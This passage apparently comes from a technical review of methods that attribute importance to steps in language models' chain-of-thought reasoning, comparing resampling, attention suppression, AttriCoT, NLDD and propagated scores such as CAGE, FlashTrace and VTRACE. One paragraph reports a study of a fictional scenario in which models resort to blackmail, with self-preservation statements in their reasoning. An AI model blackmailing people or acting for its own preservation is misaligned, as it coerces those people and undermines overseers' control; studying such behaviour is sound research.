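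$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p_{\text{replaced}}(a)\, \ln \frac{p_{\text{replaced}}(a)}{p_{\text{kept}}(a)}$$

Suppose 80% of continuations answer "19" and 20% answer "20" when the sentence stays, but 30% answer "19" and 70% answer "20" when the model replaces it. The sentence's importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. This is a total effect because every later step can change.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20. In sentence 13, it proposes converting the number to decimal, which leads to the correct answer, 19. This sentence had the highest importance in the trace. An older test interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. That test missed the sentence's importance, presumably because the proposal doesn't yet contain a result.

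Plans and expressions of uncertainty, such as "Wait", had the highest importance overall. Calculations made up a third of all sentences but scored much lower. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a similar pattern. When Bogdan and colleagues instead forced immediate answers, calculations scored highest.

Calculations can rank low even when the model needs them. After a step that plans to convert the number, almost any continuation does the same arithmetic. If the model replaces S1 in the egg example ("3 × 12 = 36") with "let me count the eggs first", it will soon write 36 anyway, and S1's importance will be close to zero. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a logical expression that a strong enough model evaluates correctly whichever step it resamples from.

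Replacing S1 with "3 × 12 = 35" would be a different experiment, and the effect would be large if the model didn't correct the error. The total effect of a step therefore depends on what replaces it. CAGE's score of 0.76 for S1 might accurately predict the effect of a wrong number but not the effect of resampling.

The same continuations show how one sentence influences another. Bogdan and colleagues compared how often a later sentence's meaning appears when the earlier sentence stays and when the model replaces it. In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place made the sentence "Starting with the 4's" 39 percentage points more likely. Adding up the 4s made a later recheck of them 22 percentage points less likely.

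These estimates are noisy. If filtering leaves 50 of the 100 replaced continuations, the standard error of a difference can reach 9 points. Some of the effects Bogdan and colleagues list are only 6 points.

### Keeping the text and blocking attention

Suppression leaves the words of the trace unchanged and stops all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. *OBC-Prune* (2026), which uses the same intervention in a method for shrinking reasoning models, writes out the mask. If the sentence occupies positions $a$ to $b$, then

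$$\tilde M_{tj} = M_{tj}\,\big(1 - \mathbf{1}[a \le j \le b,\ t > b]\big)$$

where $M_{tj}$ is 1 if token $t$ may attend to position $j$ and 0 if not, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the conditions in the brackets hold. Bogdan and colleagues measured how far each later token's predicted distribution moved, again with the KL divergence, and averaged the logarithms over each later sentence.

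In the hexadecimal problem, this linked sentence 12, where the model decides to check its answer of 20, to sentence 43, where it notes that it now gets 19, and to sentence 66, where it suggests that leading zeros explain the difference. Bogdan and colleagues used suppression mainly to trace such links and didn't use it to rank the kinds of sentence.

Suppression is meant to isolate direct effects, but it still lets influence pass through the hidden states, as does changing a premise while keeping the trace fixed. Suppressing step S1 changes the hidden states at a later step S2, so S1 can show an effect on the answer even if the answer never attended to S1.

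*Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) used a narrower mask that blocks attention from only one later position to a 16-token chunk. Information the chunk has already passed to other positions stays available, so the result is closer to a one-hop direct effect. Chang tested eight positions per trace, mostly where the model was uncertain or its predictions were shifting.

Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation it never encountered in training. The text still contains "half of 36", but the model can't attend to the step that 36 came from, and part of the measured change may be a reaction to this gap. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is partly why they compared suppression with resampling.

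### How attention compares with the measured effects

They averaged the attention weights between each pair of sentences in each head, then calculated how much attention each sentence receives from later ones, leaving out the nearest. Receiver heads are the heads that concentrate this attention on a few sentences. A sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it gets from the most concentrated heads, usually the top 16. Like Li and colleagues' score, it is a one-hop measure that counts attention from the whole later trace.

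Plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks received the most attention, and calculations received little. When measured by resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty also have high importance, but self-checks have low importance. A sentence such as "let me verify" may receive attention from the check that follows, even if the check rarely changes the answer.

The table shows rank correlations averaged over the 20 traces, with 95% confidence intervals. For the comparisons with receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues averaged each sentence's effects on sentences more than four places later.

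| | Rank correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver heads and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The relationships are consistent but weak. Receiver-head scores correlated positively with resampling in 18 of the 20 traces, and suppression did in 19, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranks. Noise in resampling lowers the correlations, so even a perfect measure would not reach a correlation of 1. The higher correlation for nearby sentences makes sense because fewer steps lie between them to carry indirect influence.

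The one-hop score predicted total effects about as well as it predicted the effects of suppression. This is weak evidence against the idea that one-hop scores track direct effects better than total effects, because suppression isn't a clean measure of direct effects. Position also complicates the comparison. Later sentences share attention with more text, but the sentences that attend to them are closer on average. Bogdan and colleagues corrected for this only by leaving out the nearest sentences.

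They also switched off the 512 heads with the most concentrated attention, out of the model's 1,920, which cut its accuracy on 32 problems from 64% to 28%. Switching off other heads in the same layers cut it to 37%. With 256 heads switched off, the gap was smaller, at 49% against 53%. Receiver heads thus seem somewhat more important than others, but this experiment doesn't test whether the sentences they attend to matter more.

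### Measuring every pair of steps

Resampling is expensive, and Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, offer a cheaper method named AttriCoT, which they presented at a workshop of the ICML conference. AttriCoT divides the prompt and the response into units, such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time, keeps the later text, and records the log-probability of every later unit's original words, averaged over tokens. It then fits a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on its causes:

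$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{st}\,[x_s \text{ present}] + \sum_{\tau<t} \beta_{\tau t}\,[y_\tau \text{ present}]$$

Here $x_s$ is a unit of the prompt, $y_t$ is a unit of the response, and each bracket is 1 if its unit is present and 0 if not. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the importance scores. For $S$ prompt units and $T$ response units, AttriCoT needs $S + T$ model runs, one per unit, as with CAGE's perturbation scores.

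When AttriCoT removes only one unit at a time and doesn't penalise large coefficients, the equations fit exactly and each coefficient equals the fall in log-probability. If removing S1 lowers the average log-probability of S2's tokens from −0.2 to −1.5, the coefficient is 1.3. Fitting a model only helps when some runs remove two units together. Doubling the number of runs by adding these paired removals improved the results by about 1% at most.

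AttriCoT, like suppression, keeps the later words but lets the hidden states between two steps change. Its coefficients can be negative, unlike the KL divergence, so they can show that a step made a later one less likely.

Wei and colleagues tested the rankings on five datasets with four models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. They removed up to 20% of the earlier units, highest-ranked first, and measured how far the log-probability of the later text fell. AttriCoT did better than the suppression measure in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it beat the better version of that measure by 3% to 19%. The test is similar to the method because both remove text and measure the log-probability of the same later words. It shows that the effects of removing units one at a time predict the effect of removing several, but it doesn't show what would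 happen if the model rewrote the later steps.

They also tried a shortcut that zeroes the attention to a unit in one layer and passes the result through a short piece of the network. It deliberately ignores changes in the hidden states of the steps in between. On GSM8K, the best version for each model scored only 35% to 51% as high as AttriCoT. The gap may come partly from leaving out influence that passes through those intermediate steps and partly from skipping most of the network.

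The importance of the prompt relative to earlier steps was high at the start of the response, then dropped, and peaked again between about 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model returns to the question to check its answer. If so, links to the prompt can be strong late in a trace, and the model may have reread a premise that looks remote.

### Corrupting a step and cutting off the rest

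Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted an error into one step, deleted all the steps after it and measured the model's confidence in the correct answer. For example, they changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". Their measure of confidence, $LD$, is the gap between the model's raw score for the correct answer and its score for the best alternative, divided by the typical spread of its scores. The metric, NLDD (Normalized Logit Difference Decay), is the percentage of this gap that the error removes:

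$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

A fall from 4 to 1 gives an NLDD of 75. A negative value means the error made the model more confident in the correct answer.

Ye and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 100 examples per task. They report that the effect peaks at 70% to 85% of the chain and that later steps have little effect or a harmful one. These are the steps at which it peaked:

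| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Only three of the nine peaks fall between 70% and 85%, so the headline range is a poor general rule. For two of the models, the effect on logic puzzles peaked at the last step, so there were no later steps to ignore. Results from chains of up to 16 steps are also weak evidence about traces with hundreds of steps.

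Ye and colleagues also point out that a low NLDD can mean that the earlier steps were already sufficient. In the longer egg example, an error in S3 ("so 17 eggs are whole") might do little because S2 still contains 18. Ye and colleagues also delete the later steps, so an early step can no longer influence the answer through them. NLDD therefore measures neither the direct nor the total effect of a step within the complete trace, and a mismatch with a propagated score would be hard to interpret.

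Gemma answered 99% of the logic puzzles correctly, but its average NLDD was −52.5. Its written steps were correct, yet corrupting them strengthened its preference for the correct answer. A score built from attention weights would still be positive for these steps.

### Attention on thoughts that don't matter

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compares attention with causal effects in latent-reasoning models. These models feed hidden states, called thoughts, back into themselves as input instead of writing out steps. Aswal and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, a small language model, with six thoughts each. They measured attention to the thoughts from the position just before the answer and then removed the thoughts.

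Coconut gradually replaces written reasoning with thoughts during training, and the mixed version goes through the training stages partly out of order. CODI learns to compress written reasoning into thoughts. The pause model, included for comparison, uses learned placeholder tokens instead of hidden states. The table gives percentage accuracy, first with thoughts and then without them.

| | Graph puzzles: attention on thoughts | Graph puzzles: accuracy | Arithmetic: attention on thoughts | Arithmetic: accuracy |
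|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause model | Substantial | 95.4 → 95.6 | Substantial | 26.4 → 21.4 |
| Coconut | Little | 98.0 → 97.8 | Substantial | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed | Substantial | 96.0 → 91.8 | Substantial | 30.8 → 39.1 |
| CODI | Little | 80.0 → 80.0 | Substantial | 41.8 → 25.6 |

On the graph puzzles, the pause model attended to its thoughts but did just as well without them. On arithmetic, all four models attended substantially to their thoughts, but removing the thoughts severely reduced Coconut's accuracy and improved the mixed version's.

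Removing thoughts can understate their influence if another part of the network takes over. So Aswal and colleagues also ran the models on a different question, copied in the thoughts from the original run, and measured how much of the original output returned. This restored almost nothing on the graph puzzles, but on arithmetic it restored much of the output for CODI and both versions of Coconut. The mixed version's thoughts therefore influenced its answers, even though it was more accurate without them.

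Thoughts that receive little attention can also have a large effect. A version of CODI built on Llama-3.2-1B gave its thoughts little attention on arithmetic, but removing them cut its accuracy from 44.6% to 23.5%. These thoughts may have affected the answer through other positions, which attention from a single position would miss. The models were small. The attention was also a plain average over heads and layers, and edges based on value vectors might have matched the effects better.

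### Which effect each score should match

A multi-hop score should agree with total effects, and a one-hop score with direct effects. Scores that follow information only through the layers, such as rollout, need a separate standard because they include influence relayed through hidden states but not influence through changes in the words.

| Score | Intervention to compare it with | Later words | Hidden states in between |
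|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop attention or value-vector edge | Block attention from the receiving step only | Fixed | Fixed |
| Rollout | Suppress or remove the source | Fixed | Can change |
| CAGE, VTRACE, FlashTrace | Change the source and let the model rewrite the rest | Can change | Can change |

Testing a method against the wrong intervention can make an accurate method look inaccurate, or the reverse. Suppose someone changes 12 to 10 in P. If the steps are kept the same, the answer stays at 18, so P's one-hop score of 0.05 looks accurate and its multi-hop score of 0.804 looks badly wrong. If the model may rewrite the steps, the answer becomes 15, and the multi-hop score looks better.

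Bogdan and colleagues replaced only sentences that the model had written, not premises in the prompt. They also used a one-hop score in their correlations, so their results don't show how well a propagated score would predict the same total effects.

### Steps that reappear and edits that don't fit

Even resampling can miss an important step if the same idea reappears later in the trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. The paper tested the method on a fictional scenario in which models resort to blackmail. With ordinary resampling, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. When the ideas were kept out, plans seemed more important than other kinds of sentence, and statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision.

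In tests that keep the text, steps that can substitute for each other, such as S2 and S3, can both score close to zero. AttriCoT's extra runs with two units removed can reveal some of these cases, but its additive equations can't represent them.

Handwritten edits bring a different problem, because the model might never have written the new text. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had effects close to zero on average. Sentences with similar meanings that the model generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. An edit may therefore have little effect because the model ignored an odd sentence, even if the original step was important.

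Resampling avoids most of this problem but requires far more computation. With 100 continuations at each of 144 sentences, one trace requires 14,400 continuations. If these average half the length of the trace, the model generates about 30 million tokens. For the same trace, AttriCoT needs roughly 150 runs over existing text, which process about 600,000 tokens without generating any.

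## Whether propagated scores predict what happens when tokens are removed

The CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE papers test their propagated scores mainly with the deletion test. On both of its measures, RISE and MAS, lower is better.

### Adding paths without changing the edges

Walker and Ewetz ran the cleanest test because they computed direct and propagated scores from the same edges. CAGE also rescales the edges and sets negative edges to zero, but these steps don't explain its advantage. In the ablation, propagation without one or both steps still beat the direct scores in 15 of 16 comparisons.

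The three sets of tasks were Math, Facts and MorehopQA. Math consists of arithmetic word problems of at least three sentences, with "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the original sentences. In Facts, the model reads nine claims from Wikipedia and has to list three of them. In one MorehopQA question, the model has to say how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name, given only the film's year, an actress and her role. It has to identify the film, then the director (Martha Coolidge), and then count the letters in "arth".

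Besides perturbation, integrated gradients and Attn × IG, Walker and Ewetz used edges based on context length probing and ReAGent. Context length probing removes the same sentences as perturbation but measures how much the model's whole next-token distribution changes. ReAGent replaces text with plausible alternatives from a smaller language model.

CAGE beat the direct scores in all 120 deletion comparisons: 40 on Math, 40 on MorehopQA and Facts with the 8B models, and 40 on the same two datasets with smaller models. The average improvement was 16% on Math and 11% on the others. The 120 results are not independent, since RISE and MAS score the same deletions and all the edges explain the same responses. Some of the differences are also tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185.

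How much propagation helps depends on the type of edges used. On MorehopQA with Qwen 3 8B, propagation lowered RISE from 0.305 to 0.230 with perturbation edges, but only from 0.383 to 0.369 with Attn × IG edges. The table gives the percentage by which propagation lowered RISE, first for Attn × IG and then for perturbation.

| Model | Math | MorehopQA | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 11 / 26 | 8 / 10 | 18 / 13 |
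| Llama 3 8B | 5 / 22 | 11 / 10 | 3 / 7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4 / 23 | 7 / 14 | 0 / 15 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2 / 21 | 4 / 25 | 1 / 23 |

Perturbation gained more in 10 of the 12 cases. The difference is large on Math and for the Qwen models, but there is no clear pattern for the Llama models on MorehopQA and Facts.

Good edges can matter more than propagation. On MorehopQA with Qwen 3 8B, context length probing scored 0.249 without propagation, far better than Attn × IG with propagation. Propagation improved the scores of all three methods that remove or replace text to between 0.230 and 0.236. Context length probing improved the least, probably because its direct scores were already good.

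Perturbation has an advantage in this test because it replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, just as the test does. That helps explain why it beats gradients, but not why CAGE improves it, since the direct scores have the same advantage.

Walker and Ewetz didn't test raw attention weights alone. The closest method they tested was Attn × IG, where the gains were mostly small, so their results are better evidence for adding up paths in general than for doing so with attention.

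### Coverage rewards even scores

On Math, Walker and Ewetz also measured coverage, the fraction of real sentences that get a reasonable share of the credit. With $n$ real sentences and $r_j$ for the share of sentence $j$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{2n} \le r_j \le \frac{3}{2n}\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the share is in the range and 0 if not. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. The largest gain was from 0.196 to 0.458, for ReAGent edges with Qwen 3 4B, and the three losses were all smaller than 0.01.

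These results are weaker evidence than the deletion results because a method can do well on this measure by scoring sentences evenly. Suppose a problem alternates three real sentences with two unrelated ones, following the pattern in the paper's worked example. The accepted range is 17% to 50%, so a method that gives all five sentences 20% gets perfect coverage. Propagation mixes the scores of several steps, which may make them more even whether or not it makes them more accurate.

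The measure also treats every sentence of the original problem as equally necessary. If P and Q in the egg example were the two real sentences, the accepted range would be 25% to 75%. The tied direct scores would have a coverage of 1, and CAGE's shares of 80% and 20% would have a coverage of 0, even though CAGE correctly ranks the eggs above the opening hours.

### Tasks where the relevant text is known

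Pan and colleagues used tasks from RULER, a benchmark whose software plants the relevant text, so it is known which text matters. In the retrieval tasks, sentences hidden in essays assign a "magic number" to a keyword, and the model has to report several numbers. In variable tracking, it has to follow a chain of assignments. HotpotQA asks questions that need information from more than one paragraph. The prompts were 1,024 tokens long.

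The table gives RISE and the recovery rate, which is the percentage of relevant tokens in the top 10% of the ranking. Of the methods compared with FlashTrace, IFR (which FlashTrace builds on) always had the best RISE score, but the method with the best recovery rate varied.

| Task | Recovery, FlashTrace | Recovery, best other | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, IFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, 2 keywords | 48 | 47 | 0.068 | 0.075 |
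| Retrieval, 4 keywords | 41 | 33 | 0.113 | 0.115 |
| Retrieval, 8 keywords | 7.5 | 7.6 | 0.352 | 0.371 |
| Retrieval, 2 values for one keyword | 56 | 58 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Retrieval, 4 values | 52 | 45 | 0.070 | 0.073 |
| Retrieval, 8 values | 20 | 18 | 0.183 | 0.205 |
| Tracking, 3 chains of 2 hops | 70 | 21 | 0.132 | 0.161 |
| Tracking, 4 hops | 76 | 25 | 0.110 | 0.102 |
| Tracking, 6 hops | 66 | 20 | 0.122 | 0.125 |
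| Tracking, 10 hops | 51 | 17 | 0.143 | 0.153 |
| HotpotQA | 38 | 34 | 0.033 | 0.074 |

FlashTrace found about three times as many relevant tokens as the best other method in variable tracking, but had only a small lead or none in retrieval. This is expected if following indirect links helps, because a retrieved number needs no intermediate steps. With eight keywords, every method did worse than the 10% expected from a random ranking, and Pan and colleagues don't explain why.

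One recursive hop was enough to find half of the relevant tokens in a ten-hop chain. The model probably restates each assignment as it reasons, so each restatement links directly to its source in the prompt.

On the four-hop chain, FlashTrace tripled IFR's recovery but had a slightly worse deletion score (RISE). This may be because removing a single assignment can make much of the response improbable. A ranking that puts one link of the chain first would then do as well on deletion as a ranking that finds all four, while recovery requires all of them. On MAS, IFR beat FlashTrace in six of the eleven tasks.

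The comparison also favours FlashTrace in two ways. First, the deletion test measured the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, but Pan and colleagues used the other methods to explain only the final answer's tokens, discarded the credit that fell on the reasoning, and rescaled the rest. FlashTrace's recursive hop also explains the reasoning, so its scores are closer to what the test measures. Second, the methods that remove or replace text scored whole sentences to save time and gave every token in a sentence the same score, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test that ranks tokens.

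FlashTrace's lead over IFR was smaller on freely written reasoning. Its RISE score was 0.128 against IFR's 0.146 on MorehopQA, and 0.348 against 0.354 on the MATH collection. Both tests used only problems the model had answered correctly, but this filter doesn't seem to explain the lead, because FlashTrace also led on HotpotQA without the filter, scoring 0.025 against 0.040 with 4,096-token prompts.

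The gap was largest on Python exercises, where FlashTrace had a RISE of 0.013 and the IFR versions had 0.707 or more. FlashTrace explained all the code that the model had written, while Pan and colleagues describe the IFR versions as explaining only the final line. The result shows how much the choice of target matters, but it provides little evidence about the value of following several hops.

### Eight methods on the same responses

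Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six collections of questions about images. Every method explained the same fixed responses from Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images and text. These are the RISE deletion scores when the test removes both image patches and words:

| Method | MMStar | MathVista | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse | VisualPuzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
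| ReAGent | 0.325 | 0.345 | 0.315 | 0.322 | 0.330 | 0.348 |
| HETA | 0.245 | 0.307 | 0.216 | 0.241 | 0.314 | 0.288 |
| AttnLRP | 0.219 | 0.274 | 0.191 | 0.229 | 0.274 | 0.255 |
| IFR | 0.222 | 0.269 | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| Rollout | 0.273 | 0.331 | 0.241 | 0.269 | 0.342 | 0.283 |
| FlowTracer | 0.226 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.242 | 0.279 | 0.291 |
| FlashTrace | 0.204 | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.212 | 0.241 | 0.268 |
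| VTRACE | 0.180 | 0.178 | 0.159 | 0.181 | 0.187 | 0.207 |

HETA combines attention and value vectors with second derivatives of the output and the effect of masking each token. Only FlowTracer, FlashTrace and VTRACE follow influence through the generated text.

Propagating scores over weak edges can do worse than using good direct scores. Rollout, which multiplies raw attention through the layers, did worse than AttnLRP on every collection and never beat IFR. FlowTracer, which follows raw attention through the text, never beat AttnLRP and beat IFR only on MathVerse. The test is somewhat unfair to FlowTracer, which isn't designed to rank prompt tokens.

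The comparison is also an independent check of FlashTrace, because different researchers ran it on a different kind of data. FlashTrace still beat IFR on all six collections, by 5% to 15%. When the test removed only image patches, FlashTrace's lead was smaller, and IFR was slightly ahead on VisualPuzzles.

Besides worsening VTRACE's RISE from 0.187 to 0.273, removing multi-hop propagation lowered its insertion score, where higher is better, from 0.610 to 0.470. With image patches alone, deletion worsened less, from 0.327 to 0.362. VTRACE's direct edges thus seem no better than those of IFR, whose average in the table is 0.249, and its lead depends on adding up the paths. (The ablation may not cover exactly the same questions, since the full method's average in the table is 0.182.)

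Part of VTRACE's lead comes from its last stage, which balances image and text by masking them and measuring the effect on the response. The test uses much the same procedure, and Yuan and colleagues didn't give the other methods this adjustment. Without it, VTRACE scored 0.200, still better than FlashTrace's average of 0.224 (lower is better).

VTRACE led less consistently on InternVL3.5-8B, a model from another family, where it lost 4 of 24 comparisons. On MMStar, FlashTrace had a slightly better joint deletion score (0.101 against 0.103). On VisualPuzzles, rollout did better at restoring the response with image patches alone (0.622 against 0.617).

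In a separate comparison, Yuan and colleagues blurred one image patch at a time, recorded how much less likely the response became, and measured how much of this effect each method's top 20% of patches captured. In the four examples they show, VTRACE was best in two, tied with FlowTracer in one and was behind AttnLRP in the other. They suggest that VTRACE can miss an image region when the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect it.

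### Blocking tokens and letting the model write again

Dong and colleagues tested FlowTracer by choosing 20% of the tokens in solutions to GSM8K school maths problems and stopping those tokens from passing information forward while Qwen3-4B-Base generated the text again. The later steps could change, unlike in the deletion tests.

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
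| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The effects follow the order FlowTracer predicts, and the differences are large. Blocking high-flow tokens changed the answer three times as often as blocking low-flow tokens. Blocking random tokens changed nearly a third of the answers, though Dong and colleagues write that blocking low-flow or random tokens had only a minimal effect.

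In the high-flow condition, 31% of the answers changed without reversing between right and wrong. These answers must have gone from one wrong answer to another or changed only in form. Reversals are therefore the better measure of damage to correct reasoning, and the contrast is even larger for them.

The table has no row for tokens chosen by one-hop attention, so it doesn't show whether tracing several hops improved the choice. One-hop scores can pass similar tests, as Li and colleagues' score did when they replaced single tokens.

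A row for random punctuation would also help, because many high-flow tokens are punctuation marks. Blocking them could disrupt the model generally, even if they carried no result needed for the answer.

### What a fixed response leaves untested

Because the deletion tests keep the response fixed, they can't measure the influence that multi-hop scores are meant to capture. If a test removes P from the egg example and measures only the answer, P seems unimportant because the model can still read the steps. If the test measures the whole response, P seems important, but only because "3 × 12 = 36" becomes less likely without it, which reflects P's direct link to S1.

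Direct attention also performs much better when the target is the whole response. P's direct weights for S1, S2 and the answer add up to 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 1.05, and Q's add up to 0.25, so P gets 81% of the prompt's direct credit. Adding CAGE's totals for all three gives P 84%. With the answer alone as the target, P's share was 50% under direct attention and 80% under CAGE. A test on the whole response can therefore hardly distinguish the two methods, even though they differ greatly on the answer.

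In the tests by Pan and colleagues, FlashTrace may therefore have outperformed the other methods partly because its recursive hop includes the prompt's direct links to the reasoning, which the other methods' scores left out. A fairer comparison would include direct scores for the reasoning and the answer together. In their main comparison, Yuan and colleagues used every method to explain the complete response, and FlashTrace's lead over IFR was moderate.

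Testing total effects instead would be practical for short problems. With a three-sentence problem, changing one number in each sentence and generating 20 responses for each change would take only 60 short generations. One could then check whether direct or propagated scores better predict which changes alter the answer.

### Unnatural prompts

Each deletion test replaces parts of the prompt with something the model rarely sees there, such as end-of-sequence tokens in the middle of a text. Halfway through the test by Yuan and colleagues, half of the removable input has been replaced.

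Replacing tokens may make the response less likely because the prompt looks strange, not just because information is missing. Every method is tested with the same substitutes, but the effect on their scores can differ. If removing a line break or a heading makes the response less likely in this way, the test rewards a method that ranks such tokens highly. A deletion test might therefore not penalise FlashTrace for giving formatting too much credit. Yuan and colleagues reduce the problem by never removing the chat template's formatting tokens.

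Replacing tokens with plausible alternatives, as ReAGent does to compute its scores, would make the prompt look more natural but can introduce false information. If "three boxes of 12 eggs" becomes "two boxes of 10 eggs", the original response contradicts the prompt, and its probability may fall further than if the sentence were missing. That could be a useful test, but it would measure the effect of a particular change rather than of removing a fact.

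VTRACE also beat the other methods in insertion tests on all six collections with Qwen3-VL-8B, so its lead with that model doesn't depend on removing tokens in a particular order. But most inputs in an insertion test are just as unnatural as those in a deletion test.

### The size of the scores

Because MAS depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, CAGE's wins on MAS are some evidence that its score sizes improved too. VTRACE lowered the average joint deletion result by 29.6% on MAS and 18.0% on RISE. Its calibration between image and text probably contributed to the larger gain on MAS, since it adjusts score sizes using the effect of masking.

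MAS can still penalise a reasonable explanation. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and a method gives each half the credit. Removing the first sentence leaves 100% of the response, because the second is still there, but only 50% of the credit. MAS adds a penalty of 0.5 at that point, although an equal split is the natural way to credit two sentences that state the same fact.

### Small models and short traces

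Most of these results come from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Walker and Ewetz tested a 14-billion-parameter model, but only in their ablation.

The responses were also mostly short. Yuan and colleagues limited them to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a current reasoning model, and the problems in Math and GSM8K need only a few steps. Pan and colleagues grouped their results by length of reasoning and report that FlashTrace's MAS stayed stable as the reasoning got longer. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the reasoning was held fixed. In a long trace, the model can attend to an intermediate result many times, so later steps may stay likely after the premise is removed, even if they originally depended heavily on it.

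The scores also vary with the choice of examples. On MorehopQA with Qwen 3 8B, direct perturbation had a RISE of 0.305 on the 500 examples in Walker and Ewetz's main test, but 0.241 on the 100 in their ablation. That difference is nearly as large as CAGE's gain of 0.075 in the main test. CAGE's gain is still meaningful because both methods were tested on the same examples, but comparing scores from different tables could reverse the order of two methods.
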